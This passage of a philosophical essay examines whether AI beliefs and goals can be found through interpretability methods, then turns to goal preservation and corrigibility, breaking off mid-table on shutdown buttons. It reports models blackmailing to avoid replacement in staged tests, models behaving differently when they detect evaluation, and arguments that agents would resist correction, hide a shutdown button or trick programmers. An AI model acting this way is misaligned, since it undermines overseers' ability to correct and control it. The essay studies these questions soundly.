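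They next trained probes to predict each square's contents from the model's internal activity. On 11 by 11 grids, a simple linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a more flexible one 75.7%. The second probe located walls imprecisely, but its best estimate of G's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned in writing about its move, the probe's overall accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of another probe, trained to predict the model's next move, rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the grid's layout towards representing what to do next.

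The researchers used the decoded maps to ask whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it believed. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model. Some failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a weak pursuit of the goal. But there are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some of these matches would happen by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%). The model still had the real grid in its prompt, and it evidently used information that the probe had missed.

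To test what the model used, the researchers took pairs of grids that differed only in the position of G or of the model, and that called for different moves. They copied the model's internal activity from one grid into its run on the other. When they copied single layers, including those where the probes had worked, the model's move changed in none of 456 attempts. When they copied every layer at once, it always changed. In a further 144 cases where both grids called for the same move, copying didn't change the move, so the procedure wasn't simply disrupting the model.

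The study therefore found no compact state that controls where the model goes. Copying every layer at the words that spell out the grid is close to giving the model a different grid to read, which an engineer could do more easily by editing the prompt. Narrower edits might work at layers or positions that the researchers didn't try.

Even a successful edit of this kind would change only the model's representation of G's location. A model instructed to avoid G would also need to represent that location, and the same probe might read it just as well. Researchers could look for the state that makes the model approach G by keeping the grid the same, changing the instruction from reaching G to avoiding it, and seeing which internal differences reverse the model's moves.

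The closest thing this agent has to the planner's goal entry is the instruction in the prompt. Anyone can read it, and an engineer could send the model somewhere else by naming a different square. But the useless keys also influenced the model's route, even though the prompt contained no instruction to pursue them for their own sake.

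## Whether looking inside settles which state is which

Suppose researchers changed GPT-OSS-20B's instruction from reaching G to avoiding it, and found an internal difference that reversed its moves. They would still need a reason to call that difference a change in the model's desire to reach G rather than, for example, in its belief about what the user wanted.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares identifying such states to Lewis's problem of interpreting Karl. But he points out that engineers can know nearly everything about how a network works, while nobody can know that much about a real person.

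### Reading a state and changing it

Engineers usually begin with a probe, a tool for reading information from a model's internal activity. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", a language model has to respond to "keys" and not to the nearer noun. A probe may detect that the subject is plural, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity. The model then became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using the information.

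Researchers similarly altered the activity of Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, so that their probe detected a white piece on a certain square instead of a black one. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

Chalmers connects these methods with two philosophical ideas about what a mental state represents. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are present. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. He thinks the first idea works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, and that the second often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine the two.

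Causal abstraction is a stricter test, because it checks a whole explanation at once. A researcher writes a simple model of how the network might do its task and matches each variable in the model to some part of the network's activity. She then changes a variable in the simple model, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the two give the same output. To avoid unnatural values, she usually copies the new value from a run of the network on a different input. The explanation's score is the proportion of these swaps that give the predicted output.

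Suppose a simulated mouse has two inputs. The first is 1 if there is cheese on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The second is 1 if the mouse is told to approach the cheese and −1 if it is told to avoid it. One internal unit adds the two inputs, and another subtracts the second input from the first. The mouse goes right if the sum is further from zero than the difference, and left otherwise.

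| Cheese | Instruction | First unit | Second unit | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approach | 2 | 0 | Right |
| Right | Avoid | 0 | 2 | Left |
| Left | Approach | 0 | −2 | Left |
| Left | Avoid | −2 | 0 | Right |

A researcher might guess that the first unit records where the cheese is. She runs the mouse with cheese on the right and the instruction to approach it, but replaces the first unit's value with the one from the last row, where the cheese is on the left. If her guess were correct, the mouse would go left, but the units become −2 and 0 and it goes right.

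She then tries half the sum of the two units, which is 1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it's on the left. Half the first unit minus half the second gives the instruction in the same way. If she changes the location to −1 and keeps the instruction at 1, the units become 0 and −2, and the mouse goes left as predicted. Every other swap also works, so this explanation gets a perfect score even though neither unit alone records either input.

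We can naturally call the location number the mouse's belief and the instruction number its desire because of what causes them: the first depends on where the cheese is, and the second on the instruction. Only these causes distinguish the two numbers, since the mouse would behave in the same way if they were swapped. The map and destination in Petersson's automatic pilot likewise can't be told apart by their effects.

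### Too many matches

Before anyone could run such tests on networks, philosophers worried that it was too easy to match a computation to an object. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. A traffic light, for example, goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states in the first and fourth minutes "green", those in the second "amber", and those in the third "red". The rock then goes through the traffic light's sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

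The usual reply is to restrict which matchings count. In the 1990s Chalmers argued that a matching must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's labels don't meet this requirement, because nothing in them corresponds to the fact that the traffic light would have turned red early if a pedestrian had pressed the button. Chalmers also required each variable in a computation with several variables to correspond to a separate part of the object.

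Causal abstraction appears to meet both conditions, since researchers test what happens under changes and give each variable its own part of the activity. But a lot depends on what counts as a part. Suppose somebody claims that the two units in the mouse don't record the cheese's location at all, and that they already contain the mouse's decision, along with a copy of the instruction. We can read off this decision with

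decision = (first unit² − second unit²) ÷ 4

which is 1 in the rows where the mouse goes right and −1 where it goes left. If we change the decision from right to left in the first row and keep the instruction at "approach", the units become 0 and −2, and the mouse goes left. Every other swap also works, so this explanation gets a perfect score too. Yet the two explanations disagree about whether the mouse has already combined the location with the instruction at this stage.

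We can exclude the new explanation by allowing only weighted sums of the units, because no weighted sum separates the rows where the mouse goes right from those where it goes left. This restriction seems reasonable here, since the formula with the squares itself combines the two inputs, while the explanation attributes that step to the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is general. If the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, a network that does a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs could be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some setting of each layer would produce each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Since each layer retains all the information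 about the input, a complicated enough matching can calculate the algorithm's variables itself.

They also trained such matchings on real networks. In one task, a language model had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They tested an algorithm that works out the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose between them. With a complicated matching, the algorithm passed every swap in models whose weights were still random. It also fitted small trained models that could not do the task.

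When the matching could only rotate or reflect the activity, which gives weighted sums of it, the score stayed much closer to the model's performance on the task during training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the restriction, though they can't formally justify that preference. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some information in ways that weighted sums can't capture. A researcher may therefore miss a real state by allowing only weighted sums, or find states that aren't there by allowing any matching.

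We could also require a matching to work on cases unlike those used to find it. The researchers' complicated matching did badly on sentences containing new names. This sensible check would have exposed some of the spurious matches, but it wouldn't help with the mouse, where both explanations work for every possible input.

### Different explanations of the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations without using such complicated matchings. They trained a network with two inner layers of three units each to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is the mouse's problem in another form, since the mouse goes left when exactly one of its inputs is −1. The network was small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively.

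They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as simple logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", that fitted the units' activity. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all. When they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out, they found 159 that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

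Some of this variety is harmless. A network can contain two circuits that do the same job, just as Turner's mouse network represented the cheese's location in several places, and the job then happens in both. Conflicting interpretations of the same units are more serious. If a unit means "both inputs are 1" under one interpretation and something else under another, an engineer editing it doesn't know which description to rely on.

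When Méloux and colleagues increased the inner layers from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, although the decline stopped being statistically significant beyond four tasks. Large language models do a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer rival explanations than these results suggest. The team accepts that its networks differ greatly from language models, but thinks anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. The team also doubts that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it would be strange to reject a completely different account because it used one more unit.

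A related problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features in large networks that they haven't named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers then examine what makes each item active. In 2024, Anthropic found an item in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

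Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only their random starting values. They matched the most similar features between the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if its similarity passed a threshold. For Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. For a much smaller model, 42% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

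Many features that appeared in only one autoencoder were still easy to interpret, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. The amount of overlap also depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent features, and earlier studies that used it with shorter lists had found that more than 90% were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. So if a designer looks for an unwanted goal with one autoencoder and doesn't find it, that is weak evidence that the goal isn't there.

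Perhaps it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, as long as each one lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it works well for the simulated mouse. If an engineer fixes the instruction number at "avoid", the mouse will avoid the cheese wherever it is, and if she fixes the decision at "left", the mouse will always go left. Both edits do what their explanations predict, so she can use whichever gives her the control she wants.

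She can be confident about this because she can try all four possible situations. Nobody can try every possible situation with a language model, so two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree in a new one.

### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even if there were a single correct list of features, it might not include any beliefs or desires. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active. It could be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even if we knew that a system was representing an earthquake happening, we would still need to know whether it believed one had happened or had the goal of causing one.

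Chalmers therefore proposes a programme of propositional interpretability, which aims to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions. Its main challenge is to build a "thought logger", a program that records these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, at least implicitly, endlessly many other propositions, such as that it is raining or snowing. He suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important.

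He finds a different obstacle in each current method. To train a probe, researchers need examples where they already know the truth, which is easy for an Othello board but hard for most of what a language model discusses. They also need to decide beforehand which propositions to look for. One way to reduce this problem is to find the parts of a proposition separately. In a 2024 study, Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to match each name to its country. They could then recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but still only a narrow range of them.

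Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody expected, but these mostly correspond to concepts, not propositions. Some may not even correspond to concepts. For example, Claude had a feature that was active when it flattered users, but a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. A model's written reasoning consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer, and it leaves a great deal out.

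None of these methods offers an obvious way to find goals. Researchers can check a probe for a piece's position against the board, but they have no comparable record of a model's goals. Chalmers suggests that features for attitudes may exist and that researchers might learn how they combine with features for propositions, but he knows of no clear example.

What a state represents may also depend on things outside the system. In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. A person there whose internal states matched yours would have beliefs about that liquid, not about water. Chalmers thinks this problem is manageable, because for most purposes a log could record the belief as being about "the clear liquid around here". That seems right for a designer who wants to predict what the system will do next in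 familiar surroundings. But to predict what it will do when someone brings it the other liquid, she needs to know which liquid the belief is about, and the vaguer description leaves that out.

Chalmers expects researchers to replace the ordinary notions of belief and desire with more precise categories over time, and he is willing to attribute goals and representations in a broad sense even to a thermostat. This avoids arguments about whether machines have minds, but it doesn't provide a test for whether a given state is a goal. The new categories would need such a test as much as the old ones.

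### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can supply such a test by looking inside. They criticise the method of listing what a belief does, finding an internal state that does those things, and concluding that the state is a belief. Their main objection is that states other than beliefs can do the same things. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says and has to be fairly consistent, so it could pass many tests for belief.

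Friedman and Duede distinguish belief from acceptance by how each varies. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer might stop treating her client as innocent when she has to decide whether to lend him money. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't detect this difference. It may not even be detecting truth, since most of the true sentences on such a list are also widely believed by experts. Gemma's shift towards "Fiat" when its instructions made the user an absolute authority could have been acceptance.

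They recommend starting with what a model does in a wide range of settings, varying its prompts, tools, instructions and how much of a conversation it is given. They draw this approach from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings through weak electric fields. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals applied across the whole body, and learned only by watching them hunt that prey produces a much more local signal. When the researchers applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

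This argument is strong against relying on probes alone, but weaker against studying internal states in general. A researcher could keep the evidence the same, vary how bad it would be to be wrong, and see whether the internal state changed. That would be an internal measurement guided by a hypothesis about behaviour, which is close to the combination Friedman and Duede want. Evidence from behaviour across settings is also limited, because rival goals can fit all the behaviour anyone has observed. A model might also act differently when it detects that someone is testing it, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

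### Words that a model is ready to say

Research published by Anthropic in July 2026 gives an example of an internal measurement that helps with this last problem. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change in the activity of one layer affects the activity of the final layer, at the same point in the text and later on, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

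J = average of ∂(final activity) ÷ ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J estimates what that activity tends to produce at the end of the network. The model's usual final step then converts the result into a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words describe what the model is disposed to talk about. Averaging J across prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt.

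The model's internal words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and 9 and then 7 appeared among its internal words. In evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, and when the researchers removed the corresponding activity, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it hadn't before. Someone who had watched only the model's behaviour in those evaluations would have thought it safer than it was.

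*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), part of a set of responses that Anthropic invited, discusses the most informative experiment for identifying beliefs. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the internal word "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello", and "Franc" when asked for the currency before the euro. This one change altered several kinds of answer appropriately, as one would expect if many parts of the network use the same state. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also contributed a response, replicated some of the original paper's findings on an open-weight model.

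But when the model had to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish. Judging by its answers, it believed that the passage was in French, yet it still wrote as if the passage were in Spanish. This resembles the walker who says that it won't rain but takes her umbrella, except that here the researchers know which internal change produced the conflict. Knowing this doesn't settle which of the two states is the belief, but an engineer can learn from it that changing only one of them won't change everything the model does with the passage's language.

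The method also doesn't solve the problem of multiple descriptions. The vocabulary contains more words than the activity has dimensions, so there are many ways to break the same activity down into words. Gurnee and colleagues deal with this by allowing only a few words at a time, and they call the exact number somewhat arbitrary.

A word also doesn't specify a proposition. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, and that training makes it reasonable to suspect an intention to deceive. In another model, the same words could reflect a suspicion that the user was being deceptive, or just the recognition that the conversation was about deception.

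The researchers came closest to changing what a model values with a new kind of training, in which the model learned to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train it directly to behave better, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared among its internal words. Removing those words largely undid the improvement, so they evidently helped to cause it. The words could have done this by expressing an aim of being honest, a judgement that the situation called for honesty, or a readiness to talk about honesty if asked.

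## Values in agents that learn and change themselves

Suppose the words "ethical" and "honest" inside the retrained model did express an aim of being honest. The aim would determine the model's lasting effects only if it kept its influence as the model learned, and learning might change how the model understands honesty. This difficulty is easiest to see with a utility function, because a programmer has to write the function in terms of some picture of the world, which an agent may replace as it learns.

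### When an agent replaces its picture of the world

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. In that case it still has its old utility function, but the function gives no score to any state in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

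Programmers could avoid the crisis by having the utility function score only the agent's inputs, such as numbers from a reward channel, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it.

He proposes translating the old function into the new model, and tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it scores 1 for standing at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The translation matches each new square to the old ones with certain probabilities, and averages the old scores:

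new U(square) = Σ P(the square matches old square y) × old U(y)

To find the probabilities, de Blanc's program looks for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back. With good maps, we can use either model to approximate the other's predictions. For example, if we translate the agent's position into the old model, predict the result of a step there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The maps should also preserve both models' predictions of what the agent will see. The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Different runs produced different maps, and the best of ten runs gave the matches below, which I have rounded. The last column applies these matches to a second goal that de Blanc didn't try.

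| New square | Matching old square | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal chances | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. For the second goal, the translation makes the middle square half as good as the second square, and it is hard to say whether that is right.

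Even the first result depends on information missing from the utility function. One designer might want the agent at the right end of the corridor because there is a door there, and another might want it three steps from the left end, where the roof leaks. In the four-square model, these two purposes give the same utility function. In the five-square model, the first designer needs the agent on square 5 and the second needs it on square 4. De Blanc's method sends it to square 5 in both cases, because the method compares only the structure of the two models.

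De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, requires too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same possible movements. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### Whether an agent would protect its goal

One might expect a capable agent to look after its goal through changes like these. The best-known argument for this comes from Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and he went through it more briefly in a talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Its steps are roughly these:

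1. A capable agent chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. Some of its possible actions would change its own software, including its goal, and such a change would affect everything it did afterwards.
3. The agent judges these changes by the goal it has now.
4. With a different goal, it would usually do less for its present one.
5. It will therefore usually avoid changing its goal, and resist anyone who tries to change it.

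Suppose a chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games of chess. Its owner wants to change its utility function so that it also values checkers. It would then play 600 games of chess and 400 of checkers. Under its present function, the change would only mean 400 fewer games of chess, so the robot will try to prevent it.

Omohundro allows that an agent might sometimes change its own goals. It might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor agent might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. These cases fit the argument, since the agent changes its goals only when this serves the goals it already has.

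The third step assumes that the agent judges the future by the values it has now. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* contrasts disliking spinach with objecting to murder. Someone who dislikes spinach only for its taste has little reason to refuse a pill that would make her enjoy it, because she cares whether she will like what she eats at the time. She would refuse a pill that made her enjoy murder, even though her future self would be content, because she judges that future by her present values. If the chess robot's goal were like her attitude to spinach, it would count the 400 games of checkers as successes and have no reason to resist.

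Two agents can want the same thing today and respond in opposite ways to an attempt to change what they want. If an agent's utility function scores only games of chess, we can't predict its response without also knowing whether it will judge the future by today's function or by whichever function it has then. An agent that judges the future by its later function could have a reason to give itself a very easy goal.

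Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to the fifth step. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that when an agent drops a goal, it never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the old goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue and chooses something that will prevent it. The critic is right if Marian wants the wall to be blue. The objection by Southan and colleagues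 works better if she wants only to succeed at whatever she is trying to do at the time. Most of the goals that worry designers are more like wanting a blue wall.

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent has a definite goal to protect. He accepts that programmers may at first leave an agent's goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm". He expects the agent to make them explicit as a utility function, partly because its future versions will need clear instructions and partly because others could exploit an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function. Thornley's example of the graduate who can't rank law against teaching showed that the threat of exploitation doesn't force an agent to fill every gap in its preferences. The need for clear instructions is a better reason, but it doesn't settle what the instructions should be. An agent in a four-square corridor that has always walked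 right until it could go no further might write down "stand at the right end" or "stand three steps from the left end", since both fit everything it has done. Omohundro's argument gives the agent a reason to protect whichever goal it writes down, but no reason to choose that goal over the other.

People also pursue goals that never become definite. *Rational Powers in Action III*, a post about the philosophy of action, discusses a person who has something else to do but at every moment would rather go on listening to the radio. If she always did what she most preferred at the time, she would never get to it. Her larger aim requires her to turn the radio off at some point, but not at any particular moment, so her preferences at each moment don't express that aim.

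The evidence from current AI systems is mixed. A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* commented that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to understand that it is a program people can switch off, and doubted that anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic to prevent its retirement. But Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes used blackmail in staged scenarios where a company was about to replace them. Some did so even when the scenario included no goal conflict, so the behaviour isn't clear evidence that they were protecting a definite goal.

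### Values that become simpler and broader

Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, describes how an agent with many loosely connected values might come to have a few clear ones. In *Value systematization* (2023), he defines this process as learning to represent earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

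In Ngo's account, an agent revising its values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals it already has, much as a physicist has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but simplify them until they care mainly about total welfare, even where this leads to conclusions that most people reject. Nobody has to simplify this much, and people seldom feel any need to systematise their taste in food.

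Ngo expects early training to give advanced AI systems a mixture of values, most of them fairly harmless. He suggests what some of these values might turn into.

| Values from training | What they might become |
|---|---|
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some ideal setting |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Human morality and coordinating with other AI systems | Benevolence towards other agents |
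| Curiosity, gaining access to tools or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |

Obedience leads to very different results in the first two rows. An engineer who found a state for obedience in a network and confirmed that it guided the network's behaviour still wouldn't know which result to expect. She also might not notice if the network stopped valuing obedience for its own sake and went on obeying because this helped it to get something else. Ngo thinks such a shift might need little change in how the system represents good behaviour.

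Values can also become narrower. For example, an AI system might value acquiring resources. If engineers then train it in an environment where money is the only resource, valuing money earns as much reward as valuing resources. If valuing money is simpler, the broader value may disappear.

Conservatism resembles Omohundro's goal preservation, but an opposing pressure favours simpler values. An agent needn't choose to be conservative, because training changes a network in small steps, which tends to keep what is already there. The same training also favours simple solutions. Ngo doubts that either pressure would win completely. An AI system that cared only about making some tiny molecular pattern would have very simple values, but its earlier self would have found them alien. He also points out that what counts as simple depends on the concepts an agent already uses, so a high-level value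 such as power may be simple enough.

This is a hypothesis about future systems. Ngo had no measure of simplicity or conservatism for values. His closest example from AI was grokking, in which a network's answers to new problems improve sharply long after it has learned its training examples. Grokking is a change in skill, and it isn't obvious that values change in the same way.

### Values spread across a mind

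Ngo expects values to be entangled with an agent's picture of the world, but he still treats each one as a concept that the agent finds desirable. Benson-Tilsen goes further in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), proposing that a human value is an organisation of many elements that also do other things, rather than a single concept, plan or piece of brain tissue. He calls such a thing diasystemic. *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023) explains the term by comparison with programming. Adding a function to a program leaves the rest unchanged, but when a program is rewritten in a different style, the new style is spread across nearly all of the program rather than located in any one part.

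Benson-Tilsen's first example is friendship. A woman picks out her friend on a crowded street sooner than she would an acquaintance. Some of her skills and habits involve him, so doing certain things reminds her that he isn't there. If the two have drifted apart, these patterns can bring them back together. Benson-Tilsen then imagines that someone deletes everything she knows about her friend and keeps only the warm feeling. She might feel it on meeting him, but it could fade quickly without shared habits to return to.

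His second example is picking up blueberries. The circuits that control his hand are suited to its size and shape, his visual system has learned to notice blueberries, and his memory tracks where the nearest ones are. He answers the possible objection that these only serve a value located somewhere deeper by saying that he can't value blueberries without being able to refer to them, and that he learned to refer to them by looking at things and handling them. He admits that different hands would have done just as well, but says that something had to play the part his hands played.

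This is a good argument that valuing blueberries depends on much of the mind, but it doesn't follow that all those parts control what he values. If he injured his hands, he would still want blueberries and would ask somebody to pass them. His hands are more like the planning code that reads the grid planner's goal entry. The planner needs that code, but the code doesn't select the destination.

A value can also be spread out and still respond to a small change. If the woman learned that her friend had been stealing from her for years, that one belief could end the friendship, along with many of the habits that made it up. But such news would be a poor means of control, because nobody could use a similar piece of news to transfer the whole friendship to a stranger.

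Benson-Tilsen claims only that human values are like this at present. He leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate from its abilities, and he mentions that people can already do so in part. For example, if someone wrote down that a certain person was a good friend and kept the note in a place she trusted, the note could carry some of the value on its own.

### Commitment to a procedure

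Benson-Tilsen's third example is a commitment to parliamentary government. He compares this value to a table, which supports many objects without being part of any of them, and he doesn't think it is spread across the mind. Someone who has this value wants a parliament to settle questions about budgets, laws and wars, including questions nobody has thought of yet, but the value doesn't determine what the answers should be.

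Such a commitment is hard to express as a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a citizen wants a new tax if parliament votes for it, and doesn't want it if parliament votes against. If the outcomes are just "tax" and "no tax", neither ranking describes her. The economist Mark Machina gave a related example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. If either child's having the treat is worth 5, the toss is worth

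0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5

so expected utility gives her no reason to toss the coin.

The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, but this eventually leads to a utility function that scores entire histories, and such a function can fit any behaviour. "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss" can be worth 6 and "Benjamin gets the treat because I chose him" worth 5. For the citizen, any outcome that matches the vote can score 1 and any other outcome 0. But an outcome that matches the vote would still score 1 if someone had bribed the members. To exclude bribery we have to add how the members voted, then whether anyone misled them, and so on.

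Benson-Tilsen accepts that one could work out a ranking afterwards from what the parliament decided, but one would also have to work out the terms for describing the possible outcomes, because the debates may produce new terms. A parliament in 1900, for example, had no position on genetic privacy. To write down the ranking in advance, a designer might have to simulate the debates closely enough to reproduce their results. The reply is therefore correct about what a utility function can represent, but it doesn't help the designer.

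A procedure can also lose its influence as the agent grows. Benson-Tilsen imagines a parliament that can't understand a new technology powerful enough to shift control elsewhere. The parliament keeps voting on everything brought to it, while people who understand the technology make the important decisions. The development might even be a new way of thinking, which is harder to regulate than a machine. He concludes that a commitment to a procedure lasts only if the procedure can incorporate whatever the mind discovers.

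### Corrigibility as a test of utility

Accepting correction is also a commitment of this kind, because the agent has to accept it before anyone knows what the correction will be. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require at least four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also ensure that any new agents it builds are corrigible.

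Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that is learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. This problem doesn't normally arise when an agent learns facts.

The "hard problem" in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Hard problem of corrigibility* is to build an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers think about it. The programmers suspect they have made mistakes they haven't found, and want the agent to check with them before doing anything large or strange. The agent would think something like "I am incomplete and there is an outside force trying to complete me". It would apply this doubt to its own calculations, so a plan with an extremely high expected utility would make it more cautious. Yudkowsky hopes this attitude has a simple core, which would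 be the same if aliens were building the agent.

Making an agent unsure of its utility function gives it part of this attitude. Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to people and a 0.4 chance of being worth −5. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If people can tell whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, letting them decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent in this position has a reason not to disable its off switch.

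An agent's reason to accept correction disappears once it has learned all it thinks people can teach it. Yudkowsky worries that a very capable agent would get the information out of its programmers in some other way, perhaps by taking them apart, and then ignore them. The programmers may also have made a mistake in telling the agent how to learn. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

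### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues therefore studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause a button press. The agent should also build only machines that obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job.

The obvious approach is to score the agent on its normal job if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the normal job is worth 10 and the programmers have a 0.5 chance of pressing the button. The agent can hide the button, which lowers the chance to 0.1, or trick the programmers into pressing it, which raises the chance to 0.9. Either action reduces the value of its normal work by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three possible values of shutting down.

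| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide it | Trick the programmers |
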